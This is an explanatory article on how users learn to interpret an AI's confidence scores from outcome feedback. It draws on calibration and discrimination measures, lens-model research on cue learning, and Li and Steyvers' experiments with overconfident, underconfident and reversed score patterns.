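# How people learn to use AI confidence scores over repeated decisions

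## Confidence scores, accuracy and what there is to learn

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate, shown with an answer, of the chance that the answer is right. People who use the same system every day see hundreds of these scores and often find out later which answers were right. They can then learn how well the scores match the system's accuracy, just as the owner of a bathroom scale can learn that it reads two kilos heavy.

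Suppose an insurance clerk checks an AI's answers about whether a policy covers a claim. The AI answers yes or no and gives a confidence score between 50% and 100%, since a score below 50% would mean the other answer was more likely. For each claim, the clerk either accepts the answer or sets it aside and works through the policy herself. She later learns the right answer from a supervisor's ruling. Psychologists call this outcome feedback.

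If the AI is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, developers can calculate its confidence score from the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text as it writes, or they can ask it to state how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one of these scores can be trustworthy while the other is far off. Users normally see only the stated number.

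The clerk relies on the AI when she acts on its answer, whether or not she says in a survey that she trusts it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that she goes with the AI when her own judgment differs from its answer. The paper separates this from her belief about how likely the AI is to be right, here called perceived accuracy. Researchers often blur the two by calling reliance appropriate only when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A clerk who accepts an answer that she correctly believes has a 90% chance of being right has not made a mistake if it turns out to be wrong, but that standard would say she has. Experience with the scores changes her perceived accuracy, and her choice then also depends on the consequences of an error for her.

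### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its scores lie above its actual accuracy and underconfident if they lie below. Suppose the clerk keeps a record of 100 answers, and the scores come in only three sizes:

| Score shown | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
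| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 10 points |

This AI is overconfident at every confidence level. When it reports 60% confidence, its answers are no better than a coin toss, and two of the twenty answers it marked as certain were wrong.

Researchers usually sum up such a table with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

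$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right and conf_m their average score. For the clerk's table, the result is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, so the average gap between score and accuracy is 12 percentage points.

Because the formula takes absolute values, an AI whose scores were too low by the same amounts would also get 0.12, though the clerk would need to make the opposite correction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average score minus overall accuracy. For the clerk's AI, that is 76% minus 64%, or 12 points. This matches the ECE only because all three gaps are in the same direction. If an AI's scores were 12 points too high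 on half its answers and 12 points too low on the rest, its average overconfidence would be zero, but its ECE would still be 0.12. The ECE also depends on the analyst's choice of bins, so small differences between published values mean little.

### Discrimination

Calibration alone can be useless to someone checking answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of an AI that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a person checking the next 100 answers can expect about 30 errors and can't use the scores to find them.

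A second AI is also right 70 times in 100 and perfectly calibrated. It marks 50 answers at 50%, of which 25 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 45 are right. If she has time to redo half the claims, she can redo the ones marked 50% and catch 25 of the 30 errors. With the first AI, she would have to pick 50 claims at random and would catch about 15.

Unlike the first AI, the second has discrimination, meaning that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation. The first AI, whose scores are constant, has an AUROC of 0.5, and the second has 0.74. The overconfident AI in the clerk's table has about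 0.66, so its scores would be more useful to her than the constant AI's for deciding what to recheck, even though its calibration is worse.

Real systems show the same split. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked one of the leading language models for its chance of resolving each of a set of open mathematical problems, and then had it try 87 of them. The average stated chance was 61.7% and the model resolved 10.3%, which makes for an ECE of 0.513. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. A mathematician who took the numbers literally would have been badly misled, while one who had learned to look only at their order would have picked out the more promising problems. (The ranking result rests on about nine solved problems, so it is a loose estimate.)

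A user can mentally correct for poor calibration. Once the clerk knows that "80%" on her screen means 65%, she can decide exactly as she would with a calibrated AI, because relabelling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect their discrimination. But she can't make a constant score informative by relabelling it. Similarly, according to Li and Steyvers (2025) in *Beyond Accuracy*, developers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training.

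Li and Steyvers also measured how much an AI's discrimination improves people's accuracy. Their 110 participants watched moving dots, judged which of four colours was most common, saw an AI's answer with its score and could then revise their own. They learned the right answer after each of 100 trials. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. Participants ended at 67% accuracy with an AI whose AUROC was 0.5 and at 78% with one whose AUROC was 0.99. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but also had an AUROC of 0.99, and its users reached 78% too. The exact figures are uncertain because each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the participants' unaided accuracy, 55%, was comparable to the AIs'. In Li and Steyvers's model, better discrimination gives no advantage when the person has nothing to contribute, because she should then follow the AI every time,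 whatever its score.

Few real systems come near an AUROC of 0.99. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on 25% of answers. To cut the error rate to 5% by dropping low-scoring answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct ones. The published values come largely from older models, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fall in the same range, at 0.79 and 0.78, on *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images.

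### Three things to learn

Most users don't keep a table and rely on what they remember of the scores and outcomes they see. From these, the clerk could learn her AI's overall accuracy (64%), whether its scores run too high or too low, and how steeply accuracy rises with the score. In her table, accuracy rises from 50% to 90% as the score rises by the same 40 points, so the steepness is about right, but the scores' overall level is off.

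She can estimate overall accuracy from outcomes alone, without the scores. A hundred outcomes are enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points either way. She could instead use a published accuracy figure for similar claims.

A user has to compare the AI's confidence scores with outcomes to find out whether the scores run high or low. If the AI is right 64% of the time, they also need to know that its average score was 76% to see that the scores are too high on average. They can learn part of this from a single score level. If answers marked 80% are consistently right only 65% of the time, then 80% is too high, but the user can't tell from this whether 60% is too high as well.

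To learn how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, the clerk needs outcomes at two or more confidence levels, preferably far apart. She also needs more outcomes, because she is now comparing two shares that are each uncertain. In the table, 20 of 40 answers were right at the lowest level and 18 of 20 at the highest, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But if 60% and 80% answers were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one in the table, 20 against 26 out of 40, would appear about one time in six. So after a hundred fully recorded answers, the clerk still couldn't be sure that an 80% answer is more likely to be right than a 60% one.

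How much a user can learn about steepness also depends on which scores the AI gives. In the *EarthRecord* test, Gemini 3 Flash gave a score of 0.9 or more in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. A user would soon find out that its high scores are a little too high, but would have few low scores to compare them with. Claude Opus 5.5 gave scores of 0.9 or more in only 1.9% of its runs and was right every time. Because these scores are so rare, a user might take a long time to notice how reliable they are.

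Sometimes a model's confidence scores are barely related to its accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of whether models can tell an author's age from a text, the correlation between stated confidence and being right was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's scores were slightly higher on its wrong answers. Average confidence scores differed far more between models than between one model's right and wrong answers.

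*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) uses two quantities to describe what a person has learned. Baseline trust is the part of perceived accuracy that does not depend on the confidence score, and confidence sensitivity is how strongly perceived accuracy changes with the score. Roughly, the clerk's baseline trust reflects what she learns about accuracy and about scores that run high or low, while her confidence sensitivity reflects what she learns about steepness.

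### Why users have to learn it themselves

Users can seldom look up how well a model's confidence scores are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and may have missed exceptions.

Independent measurements show large errors in AI confidence scores that users could learn to correct. In the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, eleven models of the 2024–2025 generation stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in research on people. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close, which the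 researchers could check against official life tables. The models put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was 9.6%, and the chance of being within twenty years at 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Confidence rose 46 percentage points from the hardest version of the task to the easiest, while accuracy rose 82. A user who had learned only that the scores were too high, and subtracted ten points from each, would have made the scores for easy questions less accurate.

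Newer models' confidence scores still don't reliably match their accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, though a month later GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But its successor, GPT-6 Sol, was 16 points overconfident when judging whether texts contained invented claims, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its accuracy also rose much more slowly than its scores, the opposite of the pattern in the life-table task. Calibration in that study depended more on the set of questions than on the model.

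The direction of the error also varies between products. On the task of naming a text's author, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports average confidence of 43% and accuracy of 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 14.9% and 16.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to its calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress that the most accurate of their fifteen models was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because the two models tie to three decimals on the paper's measure. The stronger evidence is that five of the fifteen, including several with reasonable accuracy, scored worse than a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25%.

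In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI adviser. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, while miscalibrated scores raised it by 2%. Participants tended to take the scores at face value, accepting wrong recommendations that came with high confidence and rejecting right ones that came with low confidence.

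A user who had learned to correct the scores could recover much of that loss, provided the scores still ranked the answers well. Li and Steyvers (2026) argue that if people can't learn this correction, developers have to put calibration first, which may mean accepting less accuracy or fairness, or using more computing time. If people can learn it, developers may be able to accept imperfect scores and put more effort into helping users learn.

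## Learning what a cue is worth from outcomes

A person can make good use of a badly calibrated AI if she learns from outcomes what its scores are worth. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s. They call any observable sign that is imperfectly related to an outcome a cue. For example, today's temperature is a cue to tomorrow's weather, and school grades are a cue to college results (Brunswik Society, 2025). In laboratory studies of multiple-cue probability learning, people learn to predict an outcome from several cues at once. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this task and its single-cue version.

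### A typical experiment

On each trial of the one-cue task that Malmi describes, the participant sees a number, predicts the value that goes with it, and then sees the true value. For example, she might see a 6, predict 10, and then learn that the true value was 14. The experimenter generates each outcome from a hidden rule plus a random amount, so the same cue can come with different outcomes, and even someone who knew the rule would miss on most trials.

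Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) ran a three-cue version with 57 people and 200 trials. The best weights for the cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. According to Holzworth, after 40 trials participants weighted the cues in the right order but too equally, at about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their predictions correlated at about 0.73 with the outcomes, compared with a best possible correlation of 0.83. This was a good result for the field. Smedslund's pioneering 1955 study had found that learning was slow and inefficient and differed widely between people.

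### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens, with the outcome on one side, the person's judgment on the other, and between them the cues through which she sees the outcome. In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and Todd used this picture to analyse clinical psychologists' judgments with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a set of cues best predicts something. The researcher runs two regressions on the same trials, one to predict the outcomes from the cues and one to predict the person's judgments from them.

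The lens model equation connects the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it in this form:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and what the first regression predicts for them. It measures how much the cues could tell someone who weighted them perfectly.
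- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the person's judgments and what the second regression predicts for them. It is 1 if she applies the same weights on every trial.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if her weights are in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It rises above zero if, for example, she uses a cue that the researcher left out.

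Suppose R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43. The most anyone could achieve using these cues linearly is 0.6. If the person kept her slightly wrong weights but applied them with perfect consistency, she would reach 0.54. If she had perfect weights but applied them as inconsistently as before, she would reach only 0.48, so she has more to gain from consistency than from learning more about the cues.

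Without this separation, a researcher who saw only the 0.43 might conclude that she had failed to learn. Hammond and Summers argued in 1972 that people often perform poorly because they have poor control over knowledge they already have. The three-cue experiment mildly supports this. Its participants had a consistency of about 0.90, and their judgments had a correlation of about 0.85 with the best possible predictions. That correlation equals G times R_s, so G was about 0.94, which means that inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than wrong weights did.

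Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the terms over 259 tasks from 78 papers. Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79 and consistency at 0.80. They also calculated what would happen if each person's own regression took over from her, with her weights and no wavering. Average achievement would rise to 0.64. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.)

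In the 163 tasks where Karelaia and Hogarth could compare the first and last blocks of trials, achievement rose by 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41, over about a hundred trials. They doubt that outcome feedback caused this improvement. After allowing for starting level and type of task, they found no benefit from it, although information about the cues' true weights did help. In 1980, Brehmer had drawn a similar conclusion about complex, uncertain tasks in his article *In one word: Not from experience*. But Karelaia and Hogarth also cite work in which outcomes helped people with simple tasks, such as two-cue tasks, and learning to use a confidence score may be more like those.

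Whatever people learn seems to last. Holzworth reports that Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) retested students on a one-cue task immediately, a day later or a week later, and found no sign of forgetting.

### Learning by correcting errors

The lens model equation describes how good a set of judgments is, but it leaves open how the weights change from one trial to the next. The simplest account is error correction. The learner holds an expectation, sees the outcome, and moves her expectation part of the way towards it:

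$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{old}})$$

V is the expectation, λ is the outcome, and the difference λ − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to the expectation. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version of the rule for several cues in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. In 1988, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower applied it to people learning to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms.

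Take the insurance clerk and the answers her AI marks 80%. She begins by believing the score, so V is 0.80. An answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and her learning rate is 0.1. Three such answers turn out right, wrong and right:

| Outcome | Belief before | Prediction error | Change | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.800 | +0.200 | +0.020 | 0.820 |
| Wrong | 0.820 | −0.820 | −0.082 | 0.738 |
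| Right | 0.738 | +0.262 | +0.026 | 0.764 |

The wrong answer moves her belief four times as far as the right one before it, because it surprises her more. If these answers are right 65% of the time, her belief will on average move halfway from 0.80 to 0.65 in about seven outcomes. It never settles, because each new outcome pushes it up or down. In the long run it varies around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With a learning rate of 0.02, the standard deviation falls to 5 points, but she needs about 34 outcomes to get halfway.

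A fast learner of this kind would therefore look inconsistent in a lens model analysis. On Monday she treats an 80% score as a 75% chance that the AI is right, and on Thursday, after two bad answers, as a 60% chance. Her R_s falls even though she follows the same learning rule throughout.

### Which relations people learn first

The error-correction rule in its simplest form leaves out people's expectations about how the cue and outcome are related. Brehmer (1974) proposed that people have a ranked list of possible relations and try them in order. He tested this in five experiments with 140 students, which Holzworth summarises. Students thought most readily of a positive linear relation, in which the outcome rises steadily with the cue, then of a negative linear one, in which it falls steadily, and least readily of a U-shaped one. Their speed of learning followed the same order, as did the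 rules they named when Brehmer asked during the task what rule they had in mind.

Sheets and Miller (1974) also concluded, from the errors of 80 students, that people first look for a positive straight-line relation, even when the actual relation is curved. In De Klerk and Oppe (1972), 16 participants learning a curved relation improved the straight-line part of their predictions first and the curved part later. Naylor and Clark (1968) gave nine groups of ten students a cue whose correlation with the outcome ranged across the groups from −0.80 to +0.80 in steps of 0.20. The students' predictions tended to follow the cue more closely than the outcomes did when the correlation was positive, and consistently less closely when it was negative.

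It is less clear whether people eventually learn negative relations as well as positive ones. In Brehmer's 1973 one-cue experiments, 96 students learned positive relations faster, but the sign made no difference to their final level of performance. Schmitt's 1973 dissertation used two cues and 150 trials and, according to Holzworth, found little or no evidence of learning when the cues were negative. The second cue may explain the difference, since people with two cues have more possible relations to try out.

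Some of the difficulty is in applying a rule after finding it. Brehmer (1971) asked people to assign numbers to lines according to each type of relation. People did best with the positive linear rule, worse with the negative one and worst with the two curved ones. In lens model terms, an unfamiliar relation can reduce R_s as well as G.

### Noise

Uhl (1966) had people predict outcomes over 360 trials from cues that explained 100%, 67%, 33% or 0% of the variation in outcomes, depending on the condition. Performance fell in proportion as the cues explained less, partly because the outcomes were harder to predict and partly because people's predictions depended less on the cues. Uhl concluded that any unpredictability in the outcome seriously impedes learning.

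Noise seemed to matter less in Karelaia and Hogarth's study, where people coped about as well with noisy tasks as with predictable ones. Across the tasks, predictability was unrelated to matching (a correlation of −0.01) and almost unrelated to consistency (0.08). But the tasks also differed in their cues, participants and number of trials, any of which could hide an effect of noise. Uhl's study is the better test because he changed only the noise. Brehmer (1974) also found, in a controlled experiment with 128 students, that inconsistency grew as predictability fell.

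People don't seem to be cautious enough with weak cues. Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) trained 54 students to predict an outcome from one cue, whose correlation with the outcome was 0.45, 0.70 or 0.90. In Holzworth's summary, students made more extreme predictions from the weaker cues, although the best predictions from a weak cue stay near the average. In Björkman's (1969) task, which had only two cue values and two possible outcomes, people instead relied too heavily on a strong cue and too little on a weak one. A confidence score falls between the two designs because it has many levels but the answer is either right or wrong.

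### Cues that compete

Learning about one cue can interfere with learning about another. Brehmer (1973) had 96 students learn two one-cue tasks side by side. They learned to treat the two cues differently, but less so than students who learned the same tasks one at a time. The weaker cue interfered with learning about the stronger one more than the stronger cue interfered with learning about the weaker one. In an experiment with 595 students and 400 trials, Castellan (1973) found that adding cues unrelated to the outcome lowered performance. This effect shrank with practice but did not disappear by the end, and it was largest when the useful cue was only moderately reliable.

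Adding a useful cue can make people's judgments worse. Holzworth reports that when Dudycha and Naylor (1966) gave people a second cue alongside one that had a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, performance always improved, but when the first cue's correlation was 0.80, adding a second always made performance worse. People evidently gave the weaker cue some of the weight they should have given the stronger one. The problem grows with the number of cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, average matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

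The error-correction rule has a form for several cues that includes competition of a particular kind. The learner adds up the values of all the cues present, and each cue changes by a fraction of the one shared error:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\Bigl(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Bigr)$$

Suppose two cues always appear together, both start with a value of 0, the outcome is always 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. After the first trial, each cue has a value of 0.2. Their sum is now 0.4, so the error is 0.6, and after the second trial each value rises to 0.32. The values level out at 0.5 each, though either cue would have reached 1 by itself. If the first cue had already reached 1 before the second was added, there would be no error and the second would stay at 0.

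The AI in the clerk's office may do well on short claims and also give them high scores. If the clerk already expects it to be right on short claims, the outcomes will rarely surprise her, so by this rule she will learn little about the scores, even if they are informative on other claims.

With a small learning rate and many trials, the rule ends close to the regression weights, which adjust for the overlap between cues. People learn these weights only under good conditions. Armelius and Armelius (1974) found that 64 students weighted each cue by its own correlation with the outcome, and so counted the shared information twice. An earlier experiment by Brehmer, with 40 students, had not shown this. His larger 1974 study may reconcile the two results, since students learned the right weights for overlapping cues when the task was highly predictable but showed no sign of learning them when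 it was noisy.

### A confidence score as a cue

A person checking an AI's answers is predicting one outcome, whether the answer is right. The confidence score is one cue. Details of the case, such as the length of a claim or an unusual clause in the policy, are others. The person's own view is often the most useful cue, because an answer that matches a careful reading of the policy is more likely to be right.

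Rough weights would be good enough for her. Suppose the score and her own view vary independently, and the best standardized weights are 0.5 for the score and 0.3 for her view. If she weights them equally, G is still 0.97. If she ignores the score, G drops to 0.51. The laboratory work suggests that she will at least learn to use the score, because a higher score normally means a better chance of being right, and people try that relation first. She should have far more trouble with an AI whose higher scores mean a lower chance of being right. Researchers have since tested this case directly.

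The clerk should also expect slow progress, because a confidence score is a very noisy cue by laboratory standards. In her table of 100 answers, the correlation between the score and being right is 0.30. For the well-calibrated AI that marked half its answers 50% and half 90%, it is 0.44. In the learning tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, average predictability was 0.82. A statistical test would need about nine outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.82, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.30. Even in Uhl's noisiest task with informative cues, the cues explained 33% of the variation, while the clerk's scores explain 9%. Brehmer's results suggest that, at that level of noise, she will also double-count any information that the score and the look of the claim share.

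People apply what they learn about one value of a cue to neighbouring values, which should speed up learning. Carroll (1963) trained participants on 15 of 26 positions of a mark and found that they responded to the other 11 by following the general trend. A clerk who has learned how accurate 70% and 90% scores are will therefore have some expectation about 80% scores before she has seen many of them. But if the AI's accuracy rises with its scores up to 80% and then stays flat, she would probably assume that it keeps rising and trust the higher scores too much.

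Users may also undervalue scores they rarely see. In an experiment by Bauer (1972), which Holzworth summarises, 144 students underestimated the value of a rare cue and overestimated the value of a common one. They also preferred to bet on the common cue, regardless of which was more reliable.

Confidence scores differ most from laboratory cues in having a meaning people can use from the start. A line on a card has no obvious connection with the number on the back, so the participant has to discover both the direction and the scale of the relation. A score of 80% comes with an interpretation that the clerk can use on her first day. She started from that interpretation in the error-correction example, so she has to revise an existing belief about the score.

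Experiments with labelled cues suggest that people can be slow to give up the meaning a label implies. Miller (1971) had 444 people predict students' examination results from three cues, and told all of them the true correlations of +0.48, −0.32 and +0.18. Some participants saw false labels on the cues. When the labels made the stated correlations seem illogical, everyone except the statisticians performed worse. If people let a label override a correlation they have just been told, they may well keep taking a confidence score of 80% at face value after a run of disappointing outcomes. A label that fits the facts has the opposite effect. Muchinsky's 1973 dissertation found that people learned better and more consistently when the cues had meaningful names and a positive relation with the outcome, as a reasonably accurate confidence score does.

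The lens model equation also can't detect the correction that users of a miscalibrated AI most need to make. It relies on correlations, which stay the same if someone adds ten points to every judgment or stretches them all in proportion. If one clerk takes the scores in the table at face value and another has learned the true accuracy at each level, their judgments have the same correlation with the outcomes, 0.30, although only the first clerk is too optimistic. G doesn't show the difference either, because with a single cue and a straight-line rule it can only be 1 or −1. Decades of results on matching and achievement therefore provide much evidence about whether people will notice and use a confidence score, but little about whether they will learn that it is too high. Measuring that learning requires separate estimates of baseline trust and confidence sensitivity.

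Finally, in the laboratory the experimenter prints each cue's value on the card, while the clerk has to form her own view by reading the policy. Having to do this may be an advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth found larger gains from practice when people had to work out the cue values for themselves, but they had only 13 such tasks to compare, and people started at a much lower level in them. As the clerk gets better at reading policies, her view also deserves more weight relative to the score, even if the AI and its scores don't change.

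## Learning the mapping when every outcome is shown

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn that an AI's confidence scores run too high or too low. They gave 200 people an AI with a known distortion in its scores and told them after every trial whether the AI had been right. They then estimated baseline trust and confidence sensitivity from the participants' responses.

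Participants each completed 50 trials, usually in about nine minutes. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots. The AI then named one colour as the most common, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%, and they judged whether the AI was right. The screen immediately showed whether their judgment was correct, and they earned a cent for each correct one. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the scores related to the outcomes.

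The AI was right half the time, so anyone who always gave the same response would score about 50%. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of confidence scores. The typical scores in this table are medians calculated from the paper's parameters. The best cut-off is the score above which the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, or below which it was in the reversed pattern.

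| Pattern | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cut-off | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved with all four patterns, and their odds of a correct judgment rose by about 5% to 7% with each trial. They learned both to accept more right answers and to accept fewer wrong ones. With the standard pattern, the share of right answers they accepted as correct rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of wrong answers at first but 19% by the end, when they accepted 92% of right ones. With the reversed pattern, they at first accepted 68% of wrong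 answers and 51% of right ones. By the last ten trials, they accepted 35% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones.

### A model of the learned mapping

These rates don't show what a participant believes about a 70% or a 90% score. To estimate that, Li and Steyvers fitted a model that works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 10% has −2.20. If c is the displayed confidence on trial t and v is the participant's perceived accuracy, then:

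$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}=b_t+w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Here b is baseline trust and w is confidence sensitivity. Someone who takes every score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. Lowering b makes her more sceptical of every score. Raising w widens the gap between her expectations for high and low scores, and a negative w means she trusts the AI less as its score rises.

Both numbers change after each trial by error correction. The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the prediction error is g − v:

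$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha_{b,g}\,(g_t-v_t)$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_{w,g}\,(g_t-v_t)\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The last factor in the second equation makes the direction of the correction depend on the AI's reported confidence. When the AI is wrong, w falls if it had reported 90%, because the high score was misleading, and rises if it had reported 10%, because the low score correctly indicated a likely error. At 50% the factor is zero, so the outcome changes only b. Each participant has four learning rates, because b and w each have one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

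Suppose a participant starts with the average values that Li and Steyvers estimated, a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69. The AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong. With the average learning rates for the overconfident pattern, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer, her beliefs change as follows:

1. Before the outcome, the log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of 89%.
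2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
4. Confidence sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
5. The next time she sees a 90% score, the log-odds are 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, or 82%.

Her perceived accuracy for a 50% score also falls, from 65% to 55%, although she has learned nothing directly about that score. If the AI had been right, the corresponding rates of 0.29 and 0.55 would have raised her perceived accuracy from 89% to 92% for a 90% score and lowered it from 29% to 24% for a 10% score.

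In the earlier example, the insurance clerk updated only her estimate for answers marked 80%. In this model, she would keep two numbers for the whole scale, so she would learn something about every score from every outcome. But the model can't represent an AI whose accuracy rises with confidence up to 80% and then levels off. This weakness didn't show up in the experiment because the relation between score and accuracy was a straight line in log-odds for all four AIs.

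### What participants believed before and after

The starting values imply that the average participant expected an answer with a 50% confidence score to be right about 65% of the time, and expected accuracy to rise with the score. These beliefs were fairly close to taking the scores at face value. But participants varied a great deal. The estimated standard deviation of the starting w was 1.8, so some probably began with little faith in the scores or even expected higher scores to mean lower accuracy.

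Over 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. It fell slightly with the standard pattern, from 0.61 to 0.27. Confidence sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 with all three. Participants therefore corrected for the overall level of the scores and came to give much more weight to differences between scores.

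The learning rates depended on whether the AI had been right:

| Pattern | b, AI right | b, AI wrong | w, AI right | w, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative errors. When the AI was overconfident, confident mistakes were the clearest sign of it, and participants lost baseline trust faster after wrong answers than they gained it after right ones. When the AI was underconfident, their baseline trust changed most after right answers. With the standard and reversed patterns, baseline trust changed at more similar rates after right and wrong answers.

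The asymmetry seems to be real, since the overconfident and underconfident patterns are mirror images and two separate groups produced roughly mirror-image rates. It is less clear whether the asymmetry reflects a strategy. A participant couldn't know on the first trial which errors would be informative, yet the model uses the same rates throughout. The lowest rates also come from outcomes that could have little effect on w. The overconfident AI's wrong answers typically had scores near 50%, where the log-odds are close to zero, so w would have barely moved at any learning rate. Comparing the model with a simpler one that has one rate for b and one for w would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

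The model's predictions matched 75% of individual responses. It infers beliefs from responses by assuming that someone who thinks the AI is 80% accurate will judge it correct 80% of the time. A low w could therefore mean that a person was cautious in interpreting the scores or that they responded carelessly.

### When higher confidence means lower accuracy

The average for the reversed pattern combines people who learned it with people who did not. Li and Steyvers counted anyone whose accuracy was 60% or less in the last 20 trials as a non-learner. With the reversed pattern, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with less than 15% for each of the other patterns. The true share may be slightly higher, because someone who guessed throughout would have had about a 13% chance of being counted as a learner.

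Both groups began by expecting higher scores to mean higher accuracy. By the end, the learners had an average w of −2.15, meaning that they expected higher scores to mean lower accuracy. The non-learners had an average w of 0.01, so they no longer trusted high scores more than low ones, although Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs. They had dropped the usual interpretation without finding the correct one, and their responses show almost no use of the scores.

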